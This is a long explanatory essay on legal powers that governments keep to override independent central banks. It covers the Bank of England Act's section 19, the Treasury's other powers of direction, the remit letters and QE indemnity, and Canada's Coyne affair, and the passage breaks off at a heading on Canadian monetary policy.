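# Government powers to override independent central banks, and what they teach about overriding AI policy systems

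## Independent central banks and the powers governments keep over them

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's currency and sets the short-term interest rate on which other interest rates are based. In most rich democracies, it sets that rate without taking orders from ministers. Many of the laws that grant this independence also limit it slightly by giving the government an override power, which is a legal power to replace, suspend or dictate a decision that the law otherwise leaves to the central bank. Most of these are reserve powers, meant only for exceptional circumstances, and governments have hardly ever used them.

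### What a central bank decides

At the Bank of England, for example, the Monetary Policy Committee votes on Bank Rate, the interest rate that commercial banks earn on money they deposit at the Bank. At the meeting that ended on 4 February 2026, the committee voted five to four to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026*. The government, not the committee, sets the target of 2% inflation, as the Bank of England's *Inflation and interest rates FAQs* explain. The committee moves Bank Rate to meet that target, usually in steps of 0.25 percentage points.

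*About a rate of (general) interest*, by Bank staff members Burr and Willems (2024), explains how Bank Rate affects households even though none of them pays it. A commercial bank that can earn 3.75% at the central bank has no reason to lend overnight for less, so Bank Rate sets a floor for overnight lending rates. Longer-term market rates depend on where investors expect Bank Rate to go, and a lender prices a two-year mortgage by adding a margin for risk to the two-year market rate. Between December 2021 and June 2022, Bank Rate rose by just under one percentage point, while longer-term market rates rose by nearly 1.7 points, partly because markets expected further increases.

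A rate rise lowers total spending because borrowers cut their spending by about £50 for every extra £100 of mortgage payments, while savers are less likely to spend the extra interest they receive. It also makes investment more expensive, lowers house prices (by about 4% for a rise of one percentage point, according to estimates cited by Burr and Willems), and strengthens the pound, which makes imports cheaper. Firms sell less and hire less, wages grow more slowly, and eventually prices do too.

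This sequence depends on wages and prices adjusting slowly. Before the pandemic, only about a fifth of UK prices changed each month, and UK employers typically reset wages once a year. If every price adjusted at once, a rate cut would only raise prices. Because wages and prices adjust slowly, a cut raises output and employment for a while and inflation afterwards. Burr and Willems note that monetary policy cannot raise output in the long run.

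### The inflation-bias argument

A politician facing an election may like that timing. But the standard case against leaving interest rates to politicians does not assume that politicians are cynical. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the case in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and Barro and Gordon (1983) developed it further in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The argument has four steps.

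1. The government promises low inflation.
2. Workers and employers set next year's wages on the strength of that promise.
3. Once those wages are in force, the government gains by breaking its word. Inflation above what people expected makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire and unemployment falls. It also shrinks the real value of public debt. Barro and Gordon reckoned that one percentage point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have taken about $10 billion off the real value of US government debt.
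4. Wage-setters can see step 3 coming. They ask for wages that allow for the higher inflation, and the surprise disappears.

The country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. Economists call the excess the inflation bias. In the model of Barro and Gordon, leaving aside the random variation they allow for, the cost to the government in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps. A government that takes expectations as given does best by choosing π = b/a. Wage-setters can do the same sum, so they expect b/a too. The second term drops out and the cost is b²/2a. Had the government been able to bind itself to zero inflation, the cost would have been zero. To put numbers on it, let a = 1 and b = 4: inflation is 4% and the cost is 8, against 0 under a binding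 rule. A government that people trusted to deliver zero inflation, and that then cheated, would do better still, at −8, but people who understand its incentives will not fall for this year after year.

Kydland and Prescott show that the problem arises even if the government shares the public's objectives and knows what its actions will do. They compare it to building on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, but it will pay for levees once houses are there, and people build because they know this. The government's good intentions at that point cause the problem, and the remedy is a law that forbids the building.

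Barro and Gordon find that a government's concern for its reputation can only partly substitute for a law. In their example, a government that breaks its inflation promise suffers one period in which everyone expects high inflation. If it promised zero inflation, the gain from cheating equals the later loss, but the government discounts the loss because it comes a period later. The government would therefore cheat, so nobody believes the promise. A promise of moderately low inflation can be credible.

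### Why legislatures delegate

This argument for commitment does not by itself justify an independent central bank. Debelle and Fischer point out in their 1994 conference paper, *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, that a technical office would be enough to carry out a fixed monetary rule. But no one can write a rule that covers every oil shock and banking panic. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government hand monetary policy decisions to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a central banker keeps average inflation low and can still respond to shocks, though less than the public would want.

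Adam Posen, then a member of the Bank of England's committee, argued in *When Central Banks Buy Bonds* that independence lowers inflation because the bank can refuse politicians at critical moments, not because it has an ongoing effect on expectations. If he is right, independence lowers inflation at the same moments when ministers would be most inclined to use an override.

After the Second World War, many countries nationalised their central banks and ran them as an arm of government policy. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) recounts how independence spread from the late 1980s. In *Models of Central Banking and the Organisation of the Bank of England*, Allen (2022) describes the usual result as a publicly owned bank whose leaders are appointed by the government but which manages monetary policy on its own. In Britain, a Treasury representative attends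 the rate-setting meetings but has no vote.

The evidence for this arrangement is good but not overwhelming. Debelle and Fischer report that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. The relationship did not hold once the sample included developing countries, and even among rich countries, strong public dislike of inflation may have produced both the independence and the low inflation. Independence also did not reduce the output lost in bringing inflation down. By their figures, Germany, with its famously independent Bundesbank, lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point of inflation it removed between 1981 and 1986, while the United States lost about 1.8% per point between 1980 and 1984. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent.

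### Goals and instruments

Their proposed limit rests on a distinction that has since become standard. A central bank has goal independence when it is free to choose its objective, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence when it is free to choose the interest rate and other tools, even if others set the objective. In 1994 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, since its inflation target came from an agreement with the government. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither. The US Federal Reserve, with its vague mandate, had a good deal of both.

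Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have instrument independence but not goal independence. Mishkin (2018), a former Federal Reserve governor, likewise holds that the central bank in a democratic society should be goal dependent if possible. Debelle reaffirmed his view in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a speech for the Reserve Bank of Australia, while acknowledging that the legitimacy of independence was again under scrutiny.

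### The democratic objection, and what an override adds

A rise in interest rates moves income from borrowers to savers, and a fast disinflation puts more people out of work than a slow one. Elected governments normally answer to voters for such choices, but voters cannot remove a member of a rate-setting committee. Central bankers have long conceded that they must answer to elected governments. Montagu Norman, Governor of the Bank of England, wrote in 1929 that the Bank could press its advice to the point of nagging, but always "subject to the supreme authority of the government" (quoted in Fry, Julius and colleagues). Masaaki Shirakawa, a former governor of the Bank of Japan, said that "in a democratic polity, a central bank cannot be a kingdom".

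Letting ministers set the goal answers much of this objection. But the bank could still pursue the agreed goal in a way that wrecks the economy, or a war or financial collapse could make the goal a bad one before anyone has revised it. An override lets the government intervene in those cases. Chant (2022), in *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence*, calls it a "safety valve" for times when monetary policy goes badly wrong, and adds that the threshold for using it must be high.

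The inflation-bias argument explains the high threshold. A government that can overrule the bank whenever it likes is back at step 3, and wage-setters will allow for that, but one that can never overrule it has no remedy when the bank is badly wrong. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model formalizes this trade-off by letting the government override the bank, but only at a cost.

### Four forms of override

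National laws differ a great deal in wording, but four forms recur.

A **direction** is a formal, binding instruction from the government to the central bank on what policy it must follow. While it is in force, the bank loses its instrument independence over whatever the direction covers. Examples are Canada's written directive and the directions the British Treasury can give under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998.

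A **request to postpone** is a formal request from the government that the bank delay a decision. Japan's government can make one. The bank may or may not have to agree. A delay leaves the old interest rate in place, which in a crisis can matter as much as a direction, though this form looks the mildest because ministers do not choose the rate.

The government can also **temporarily replace the bank's objective**, as New Zealand's 1989 law allowed. Ministers substitute another goal for the one in the statute for a limited time, and the bank still chooses the interest rate to meet it. The British government sets an inflation target each year, but this is not an override because the statute gives ministers that job.

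Finally, some statutes contain a **dispute procedure**, a sequence of steps for the two sides to follow when they cannot agree. The economist Mitchell notes that in Australia the procedure has involved the government putting its objections before both houses of parliament. A dispute procedure may well end in a direction, but it requires the two sides to argue first, often on the record.

### Other ways to get a different interest rate

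A government can also dismiss the governor. Chant treats dismissal as another version of the safety valve, but unlike a direction, it does not oblige ministers to name the policy they want and answer for it. A successor or a committee then decides the policy. The law may also require grounds for dismissal. Canada's governor, for example, serves "during good behaviour" and not at the government's pleasure. In practice, a direction can also lead to a change of governor, since a governor who will not carry it out is likely to resign.

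A legislature can amend an ordinary statute that governs the central bank, whether or not the statute contains an override. An amendment permanently changes the bank's powers instead of settling one disagreement. Mishkin's examples include the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. Euro area governments cannot do this because the European Central Bank's statute is a protocol to the EU treaties, and no national parliament can amend it by ordinary legislation.

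Governments can also use public criticism, private calls or hints about reappointment to pressure the bank to change its decisions without any legal instruction. Mishkin complained in 2018 that President Trump had broken the "Rubin rule", under which presidents do not comment on current monetary policy. Such informal pressure needs no trigger and may leave no record. If the bank gives way, outsiders cannot easily tell whose decision it was.

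### Reading an override clause

Two clauses of the same form can give a government very different amounts of power. Six questions bring out most of the difference.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An emergency, a failed attempt to agree, or simply the government's opinion of the public interest |
| Who decides? | One minister, the cabinet or the head of state on ministers' advice; and who judges whether the trigger has occurred |
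| What does it cover? | The interest rate, the objective, the timing of a decision, or any of the bank's functions |
| How long does it last? | A fixed term, a renewable term, or until the government withdraws it |
| Who must be told? | The bank alone, parliament, or the public, and how soon |
| Must the legislature approve? | Approval in advance, approval within a deadline, a power to annul, or no vote at all |

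The answers interact. A strict trigger offers little protection if the minister who wants to use the power also decides whether the trigger has been met and no court will review that decision. Requiring the government to send a direction to parliament is a weaker check than requiring parliament's consent, although publicity alone can make a government reluctant to use the power. The duration of a direction matters for a reason specific to monetary policy. Wages change about once a year, so a direction that lapses after three months will end before much of its effect has reached prices.

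Statutes are also an imperfect guide to what happens in practice. Chant gives the example of the Bank of Canada, which places lower in one well-known ranking of central bank independence because the law lets it lend to the government. Such loans appear in its year-end accounts only once, in 1935.

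## United Kingdom: the Treasury's power of direction in extreme economic circumstances

Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank of England binding directions on monetary policy in an economic emergency. An order under the section is public, lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days (not counting recesses), and cannot last longer than three months. No chancellor appears to have made one. Ministers have had much more influence through routine arrangements, namely the annual letter that sets the inflation target and the Treasury's promise to cover losses on the Bank's bond purchases.

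### What section 19 provides

The section, headed *Reserve powers*, has seven subsections. Subsection (1) lets the Treasury give the Bank directions after consulting the Governor, whose agreement it does not need, if it is satisfied that the directions are "required in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". The public interest alone would be an easy test to pass, since any chancellor who disagrees with the Bank will think that overriding it serves the public interest. The requirement of extreme circumstances excludes ordinary disagreements about interest rates.

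Section 19 does not define "extreme", and the Treasury judges whether the circumstances qualify. Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, point out that courts could still rule on whether a particular use of the power was lawful. (Salib was a lawyer at the Bank, writing in a personal capacity, and Skinner a legal scholar at the Wharton School.) A court would probably find it easier to strike down an order made without consulting the Governor than one based on a doubtful view of the economy.

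The subsection does not list what a direction may contain. Presumably the Treasury could fix Bank Rate at a given level, forbid an increase, or halt the Bank's sales of government bonds.

Parliament gave the Monetary Policy Committee responsibility for monetary policy and set rules for its membership and meetings. A direction that fixed Bank Rate would conflict with these provisions, so subsection (2) lets the Treasury use the same order to make "consequential modifications" to them. On a natural reading, the Treasury could suspend the committee's vote on a rate that ministers had already fixed, but could not restructure the committee in ways unrelated to the direction.

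Under subsection (3), the Treasury must lay the order before Parliament after making it. The order can therefore take effect before Parliament debates it, which matters if markets are collapsing over a weekend. However, ministers cannot lawfully keep it secret.

Under subsection (4), an order lapses at the end of 28 days, counting the day the Treasury made it, unless both the Commons and the Lords have approved it by then. Subsection (5) excludes from the 28 days any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. Subsection (6) ends every order after three months, even if both Houses have approved it.

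Finally, subsection (7) suspends section 11 of the Act for as long as the order is in force. Section 11 sets the Bank's monetary policy objectives, which are to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. If section 11 still applied, a direction to hold rates down during high inflation would leave the Bank with two contradictory legal duties. But subsection (7) has no exception for a narrow direction. If the Treasury only ordered the Bank to stop selling bonds, the committee would still set Bank Rate but, on the wording of the Act, would have no statutory objective. The Treasury would presumably have to supply one in the order.

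### An order from start to finish

Suppose a banking panic breaks out in December 2026 while inflation is above target. The committee intends to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%, and the Chancellor believes this would cause several banks to fail. After consulting the Governor, the Treasury makes an order on Thursday 10 December directing the Bank to hold the rate at 3.75%. Both Houses are adjourned for Christmas from 18 December to 3 January.

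| Date | Days counted | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | 1 | The order takes effect and section 11 ceases to apply |
| 17 December | 8 | Parliament sits for the last time before Christmas |
| 18 December to 3 January | none | The order stays in force, but these 17 days do not count |
| 4 January | 9 | Both Houses return and the count resumes |
| 23 January | 28 | The order lapses at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved it |
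| 9 March | not applicable | The order lapses at the end of the day even if both Houses approved it |

The direction can therefore run for 45 days without a vote. If the Commons approved it and the Lords did not, it would still lapse on 23 January. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons pass a bill over the Lords' objections, do not apply to such orders, so the unelected Lords can end a direction that the Commons supports. Once the order lapses, section 11 applies again and the committee can raise the rate at its next meeting.

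Recesses weaken this check because they do not count towards the 28 days. An order can last about 92 days at most, and one made on the first day of a six-week summer recess could stay in force for 70 days before it needed approval. Ministers could recall Parliament sooner, and in a real emergency they would come under heavy pressure to do so, but section 19 does not oblige them to. It also does not prohibit a second order when the first expires. A government with a reliable majority in the Commons and a compliant House of Lords could presumably renew a direction every three months, as long as the circumstances were still extreme.

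### From 1946 to 1998

The Treasury's earlier power had none of these limits. It came from the Bank of England Act 1946, which nationalised the Bank and which the Labour Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, called "a streamlined Socialist statute". Section 4 let the Treasury, after consulting the Governor, give the Bank any directions it thought "necessary in the public interest". There did not have to be an emergency, directions could last indefinitely, and Parliament had no vote on them. Salib and Skinner note that the Treasury did not have to tell Parliament or the public that it had given a direction.

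In 1957 the Chancellor, Peter Thorneycroft, found that this broad power did not reach as far as he wanted. He was worried about inflation and the weak pound, and wanted the commercial banks to cut their lending by 5%. The Governor, Cameron Cobbold, refused to order them to do so. The 1946 Act let the Treasury direct the Bank, but a separate provision covered the commercial banks. It let the Bank direct them, with the Treasury's authority, if the Bank itself thought this necessary in the public interest. The legal advice to Thorneycroft was that he could veto an instruction to the banks but probably could not compel one, because the initiative seemed to lie with the Bank. The dispute ended without a direction. Bank Rate rose from 5% to 7% that September, and the government settled for holding bank lending steady.

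Thorneycroft's difficulty was that a power to direct an institution does not automatically include control over its powers over others. Chancellors had less need of a legal instruction on interest rates, since until 1997 they had the final say over Bank Rate in practice.

In 1988 Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, proposed giving the Bank control of monetary policy. He told Margaret Thatcher that a later government could repeal the law, since Britain has no written constitution, but that just announcing the intention to repeal it would badly damage market confidence. Thatcher did not take up the idea, but Gordon Brown did in 1997, and the 1998 Act made it law. The Act removed monetary policy from the Treasury's 1946 power of direction and placed it under a new power in section 19, with the emergency test, the time limits and the parliamentary vote.

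The EU treaties forbid national central banks to take instructions from their governments. Britain could keep a power of this kind only because it had secured an exemption during the Maastricht negotiations.

The 1946 power still covers much of what the Bank does outside monetary policy. Baroness Noakes, a former non-executive director of the Bank, tried to persuade the Treasury to give up the power when Parliament was considering the Financial Services and Markets Bill in 2023. She told the House of Lords that the Treasury "was absolutely sure it needed to keep it" (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate*, 2024), and concluded that the power must count as a live part of the Bank's constitution, even though no government has used it.

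### Powers over supervision and financial stability

Parliament added two more powers of direction in 2012, which makes four in all.

| Power | When the Treasury may use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General power (1946) | When it thinks a direction necessary in the public interest | Much of the Bank's work, but not monetary policy |
| Section 19 (1998) | When the public interest and extreme economic circumstances both require it | Monetary policy |
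| International obligations (2012) | To make the Bank comply with EU law or other international obligations | Supervision of financial firms |
| Financial stability (2012) | In a financial crisis that puts public money at risk | Emergency lending and the handling of failing banks |

The power over international obligations applies only to the rules for supervising banks and other financial firms, so ministers cannot use it to influence interest rates.

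The financial stability power could matter more in a crisis. It is in section 61 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which Better Regulation's *Treasury power of direction* reproduces. Subject to further statutory conditions, the Treasury can use the power if the Bank has formally warned the Treasury that a problem may require public funds, or if the Treasury has already provided certain kinds of financial assistance.

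The Treasury can then order the Bank to lend to one or more financial institutions on terms it would not normally offer. It can also direct how the Bank uses its powers over failing banks, for instance to transfer a bank to a buyer or write down its capital. The section excludes "ordinary market assistance offered by the Bank on its usual terms". This exclusion protects monetary policy, because the Bank makes Bank Rate effective through its routine dealings with commercial banks. A chancellor therefore cannot lower interest rates across the economy by presenting the change as a bank rescue.

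Section 19 and section 61 therefore cover different emergencies. The Treasury would need section 19, and a vote in both Houses, if it thought interest rates were disastrously high, and section 61 if it thought the Bank should be rescuing a particular lender. The Chancellor faced the second kind of problem in autumn 2007, before section 61 existed.

### Whether Alistair Darling used an override

When credit markets seized up in 2007, the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, believed that banks urgently needed cash that only the Bank of England could lend, and that its Governor, Mervyn King, was responding too slowly. Darling wrote in his memoirs that he was "so desperate" that he asked Treasury officials "whether or not we could order the Bank to take action". According to Salib and Skinner, who quote this passage, no British government has ever used any of its powers to override the Bank.

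John Redwood, a former Conservative cabinet minister, gave a different account in September 2026. He wrote that Brown's reforms let the Chancellor override the Bank in the public interest, and that Darling, "like some other finance ministers", had to use this power to stop the Bank's extreme tightening from bringing down more banks. Redwood gave no date for this intervention and cited no order or other document.

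The claim does not fit any of the legal powers. An order under section 19 would have been a statutory instrument laid before Parliament, and both Houses would have had to approve it for it to last beyond its first few weeks. Neither Redwood nor Salib and Skinner identify such an instrument. Darling could not have used the financial stability power, because Parliament created it two years after he left office.

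That leaves the general power of 1946, which is harder to rule out because the Treasury could have used it without telling anyone. The best evidence that it did not comes from George Osborne, Darling's successor, who confirmed to the Commons Treasury Committee in 2011 that previous chancellors had "never used the power". Osborne, a Conservative, had no obvious reason to protect a Labour predecessor. Baroness Noakes said the same in 2024. Darling himself described his frustration at being unable to make the Bank act, which he would hardly have done if he had given it an order.

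The interest rate record does not support Redwood either. The committee raised Bank Rate in July 2007, before the crisis broke, and only cut it over the following decade. He may mean the shortage of emergency lending, or the pressure that Darling put on King, but neither amounts to an override.

Salib and Skinner's account is therefore much better supported. Readers can check its claims about section 19 against a public register of instruments, but its claims about the 1946 power depend on the word of people in a position to know.

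It is less clear why Darling did not use the 1946 power. That power excluded monetary policy, but emergency lending to a troubled bank is not obviously monetary policy. Its wording did not specify when he could give an order or what the order could contain, so he was asking for legal advice during the crisis. The terms of the 2012 power settle both points in advance, and Salib and Skinner trace that power to the concerns Darling raised.

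The episode also showed how a government can put pressure on a governor without giving an order. King's first term was due to end in 2008, and newspapers speculated about whether the government would reappoint him. Brown, by then Prime Minister, accepted Darling's recommendation to keep him "with some reluctance". David Cameron, the Leader of the Opposition, argued that the power to reappoint created instability, and proposed a single term. His government put this into the Financial Services Act 2012, which also gave ministers a new formal power over the Bank. Governors now serve one term of eight years, so ministers can no longer use the prospect of reappointment to influence them.

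Ministers cannot dismiss a governor for disagreeing with them. Only the Bank's board, known as the Court, can remove one, and only for prolonged absence, bankruptcy or being "unable or unfit" to do the job. If a governor refused to carry out a lawful direction, the Chancellor would have to persuade the Court that the refusal showed unfitness, or ask a judge to enforce the direction.

### The yearly remit letter

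In normal times, the Chancellor influences monetary policy mainly through the remit letter, which defines price stability and sets out the government's economic policy. The Treasury must issue one at least once a year. The letter is not an override, but its effect on policy can last longer than an override's.

Chancellors have used the remit to make real changes. In 2003, Brown switched the target from a measure based on the Retail Prices Index to the Consumer Prices Index, which Redwood calls a softer target. In 2013, after a Treasury review, the chancellor revised the remit to recognise that the committee might give guidance about the future path of interest rates, and that after a large shock it could face a trade-off between bringing inflation back to target quickly and keeping output stable.

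John Healey, the current Chancellor, made no such change in October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026), he reconfirmed the 2% target, wrote that conflict in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices, and repeated that the government "respects and fully supports" the committee's operational independence. He added that any changes to the remit would ordinarily be made at fiscal events such as budgets.

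Healey could have raised the inflation target to 3%. Inflation was 3.1% in August, and the Bank expected it to exceed 4% early in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Bank of England shifts tone toward rate hikes* (2026). A 3% target would have put the August figure almost on target, which would have weakened the case for higher interest rates. He would not have needed an emergency or a vote in Parliament, and the new target would not have expired after three months. But wage-setters and investors would probably have expected more inflation, for the reasons Barro and Gordon give, and long-term interest rates might have risen even if Bank Rate did not.

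However, the remit gives the Chancellor no direct control of Bank Rate. If, in a crisis, the committee chose a rate that the Chancellor considered ruinous, the Treasury could override it only under section 19.

The remit also requires the Governor to exchange open letters with the Chancellor if inflation moves more than one percentage point from the target in either direction. According to HM Treasury's *Open Letters* (2025), the Governor must give the reasons for the miss, the committee's response and how long the committee expects inflation to take to return to target. The letter must also describe the trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. If inflation is still more than a point off target after three months, the Governor must write again.

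One such exchange took place on 30 April 2026, after inflation reached 3.3% in March. In the reply, HM Treasury's *CX inflation open letter* (2026), the Chancellor acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip to 3.1% in the second quarter and return to 3.3% in the third because of the Iran war. The Governor has to explain the committee's decisions, but the Chancellor's reply cannot reverse them. Baroness Noakes thinks this form of accountability is too weak. She told the Lords that after the inflation of the early 2020s, the Governor had faced a few uncomfortable committee hearings and written a few letters, and nobody had taken responsibility.

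### Consent and indemnity for bond purchases

The Treasury has more direct leverage over quantitative easing, in which the Bank creates money and buys bonds, mostly government bonds (gilts), to lower long-term interest rates. The Bank buys them through a subsidiary, the Asset Purchase Facility. When the programme began in 2009, Darling and King set out its terms in public letters. The committee would decide on purchases for monetary policy purposes, and the Treasury promised not to change its plans for issuing debt in response.

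The Treasury also agreed to indemnify the Bank, so taxpayers bear any losses on the bonds and the Treasury receives any profits. The facility pays for its bonds with money on which the Bank owes interest at Bank Rate. This was profitable while Bank Rate was close to zero, but when Bank Rate rises above the yield on the bonds, the facility pays out more than it earns. Higher rates also lower bond prices, so the facility loses more when it sells bonds for less than it paid.

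Each expansion of the programme needed a letter of consent from the Chancellor. By Redwood's count, Darling approved £200 billion of purchases, Osborne £175 billion, Philip Hammond £70 billion and Rishi Sunak £450 billion, a total of £895 billion. Redwood also cites an estimate by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that the bonds will cost taxpayers £288 billion between autumn 2022 and 2036.

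A chancellor could therefore have blocked a round of purchases that the committee wanted by refusing consent. This veto over one instrument of monetary policy requires neither extreme circumstances nor a vote in Parliament. However, a chancellor cannot force the committee to buy bonds by offering to cover the losses. Covering the losses also gives the Treasury a financial interest in the committee's later decisions, because each rise in Bank Rate adds to the taxpayer's bill.

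Andrew Tyrie, then chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, warned that the indemnity might easily tempt the Treasury or politicians to put "undue pressure" on the Bank, as quoted in Financial Reporter's *Treasury Committee launches inquiry into monetary policy*. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee later asked for the deed containing the indemnity to be published, as its chairman, Lord Bridges, recalled in the 2024 debate published by Parallel Parliament. Parliament would see a section 19 order from the start, but the deed, which covers hundreds of billions of pounds of public risk, was not available to the committee's readers.

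The boundary between the Bank's decisions and the Treasury's became less clear in September 2026. On 17 September the committee paused its bond sales for six months and began to overhaul how it reduces its holdings. Under the plan, £120 billion of the longest-dated gilts will be set aside rather than sold, and the rest of the gilts held for monetary policy will be gone by the end of 2034. The Treasury will review a model in which the government would buy all the gilts the Bank wants to sell.

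Redwood writes that the Chancellor "authorised" the change and concludes that the Treasury still holds most of the power. ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* reports that Healey "acknowledged" a decision by the committee, and wrote to the Governor that the committee has statutory independence. The sequence of events fits ABC Money's account better, because the committee announced the pause. But Redwood is right that the Treasury carries the losses and that the plan to sell gilts to the government cannot work without the Treasury's agreement. Healey could be involved in the decision without using section 19, and an outsider cannot tell how much the prospect of further losses influenced the committee.

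### The 2026 inquiry into the Bank's independence

The Lords committee had already proposed a parliamentary review of the Bank's remit and operations every five years. On 24 September 2026, a week after the change to bond sales, the Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into whether monetary policy independence still works. Its chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the system was "fit-for-purpose 30 years later". The committee noted that inflation has averaged 2.5% since 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of independence. Baroness Noakes pointed out in 2024 that inflation was already at its target when the Bank gained control of interest rates, and that globalisation helped to keep it low afterwards.

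The inquiry covers the Bank's record on inflation, how bond purchases and sales affect the case for independence when public debt is high, the mix of expertise on the Monetary Policy Committee, and how well monetary policy fits with financial stability. This list comes from *Парламент Британии оценит, отвечает ли мандат Банка Англии современным реалиям*, a report by the Russian news agency Interfax based on the Financial Times. The report does not mention section 19.

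In its evidence, the Bank argued for keeping the framework's essential principles and improving its machinery where that serves the long-term public interest. It conceded that inflation had been well above target for much of the past five years and that quantitative easing had sometimes been controversial. According to UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review*, which summarizes a City A.M. report, the Bank also opposed any change to the 2% target and wanted to keep quantitative easing available.

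The Bank noted several British arrangements that are unusual abroad. The government sets the remit every year, while other countries review theirs perhaps every five. Open letters are relatively uncommon elsewhere, and British ministers have somewhat more discretion over appointments to the committee than ministers in most advanced economies. The Bank recalled that in 1998 the economist Charlie Bean expected inflation to be far enough from target to require a letter 40% to 60% of the time, but the first letter came only after ten years.

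ABC Money's account of the evidence does not mention section 19 either. It describes the arrangements that ministers and the Bank use every year. Salib and Skinner see more value in the formal powers, and argue that narrow, explicit overrides with parliamentary oversight may protect a central bank better than having no override at all.

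## Canada: the Coyne affair and the written directive

Section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act lets the finance minister give Canada's central bank a binding written directive on monetary policy. A disagreement between the minister and the Bank is enough to allow a directive, whereas Britain's section 19 requires extreme economic circumstances. Parliament added the power in 1967. Six years earlier, the government had no legal means of instructing the Bank and tried to remove its governor by act of Parliament. No minister has issued a directive, and Canadian writers generally expect that a governor who received one would resign.

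### Two sovereigns

The Bank of Canada opened in 1935 under private ownership, and the government had bought all the shares by 1938. Early finance ministers accepted that the government was ultimately responsible for monetary policy and that a governor who disagreed with it would have to leave. One of them, Charles Dunning, said in 1936 that there could not be "two sovereigns in a single state".

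The Act did not contain this principle. The Bank's directors chose the governor with cabinet's approval, but neither they nor cabinet could dismiss him. The law also did not require him to consult the minister. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008) adds that the governor could veto his own board's decisions. Cabinet could overturn the veto but could not initiate a change of policy.

By the mid-1950s the Liberal finance minister, Walter Harris, had abandoned Dunning's principle. He held that the government was responsible for taxes, spending and debt, and that the Bank alone was responsible for monetary policy, a position that *The Value of a “Coyne”* (Macfarlane 2008) calls the Harris Doctrine.

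Who was responsible for monetary policy mattered more once Canada let its dollar float in 1950. A country that fixes its exchange rate against the US dollar has to keep its interest rates close to American ones, whoever is in charge. With a floating dollar, the Bank could set its own policy. James Coyne, who became governor in 1955, used that freedom to slow the growth of the money supply and hold down inflation. From November 1956 he kept Bank Rate a quarter of a point above the yield on three-month Treasury bills.

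### The quarrel over tight money

John Diefenbaker's Conservatives took office in 1957 and won a huge majority in 1958. They wanted faster growth and lower unemployment, and many of them blamed Coyne's "tight money" for preventing both. Coyne denied that his policy was tight and said it was sound.

The government's own borrowing made matters worse. In 1958 it exchanged $6.4 billion of wartime bonds paying 3% for new ones paying up to 4.5%. Interest rates later rose to record levels, according to *By All Accounts* (Nankivell, 2010), a history published by the Bank.

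As an opposition member in 1956, Donald Fleming argued that a government could not shed its responsibility for the central bank's actions. By 1961, as finance minister, he was answering complaints about interest rates by saying that the government had "no power over the Bank of Canada" and was not responsible for what it did. The Liberals, who had said much the same in office, now insisted that the government was responsible.

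Coyne gave no speeches between June 1957 and October 1959, then gave 14 by June 1961. He criticised budget deficits and foreign borrowing, which were the government's responsibility, and some foreign investors mistook his views for official policy. In December 1960, seventeen economists wrote to Fleming calling for Coyne's resignation.

### The pension, the bill and the Senate

Coyne's term ran until 31 December 1961. In February of that year, cabinet decided unanimously not to reappoint him and to say nothing until his term ended, because asking him to resign might "precipitate a battle royal".

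On 21 March Fleming learned that the Bank's directors had roughly doubled the governor's pension, to $25,000 a year, more than twelve months earlier. A Finance official had attended the meeting but had not told him. Coyne had neither proposed the increase nor voted on it, and ministers privately admitted that they had no real grounds for attacking his integrity. They attacked it anyway. (Under the current Act, cabinet must approve any by-law that gives a governor a pension for retiring for reasons other than age or disability.)

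On 30 May, Fleming asked Coyne to resign. The two men later disagreed about the reasons Fleming had given. Fleming said his main reason was that the government planned policies Coyne was sure to oppose. Coyne recalled being told that he should not serve seven more months knowing he would not be reappointed. On 13 June the directors voted nine to one that he should resign. He refused, and released his letters to Fleming to the press. He later said he would have complied if the government had not brought up the pension.

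Only Parliament could remove Coyne, so the cabinet began proceedings on Bill C-114 on 20 June, the day of Fleming's budget. The bill's single sentence declared the governor's office vacant. The Conservatives refused to let a Commons committee hear Coyne, and the bill passed second reading on 4 July by 153 votes to 42.

The Liberals controlled the Senate, whose banking committee questioned Coyne for nearly six hours and heard no other witness. Coyne told the senators that he could not be in conflict with the government over monetary policy, because the government said it had none. The committee found no misconduct and recommended dropping the bill. Coyne had already indicated that he would resign, so some senators saw no need for the bill. Once the Senate cleared him, he resigned, on 13 July 1961 by Nankivell's account.

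Coyne's early departure had gained the government less than six months. A poll cited by Macfarlane found that 60% of those who knew of the affair sided with Coyne, and 9% with the government. The Conservatives lost their majority in 1962, falling from 208 seats to 116, though nobody can say how much the affair contributed. Macfarlane nevertheless thinks ministers were right to want Coyne out, because he was campaigning against an elected government's policies.

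### Whether policy was too tight

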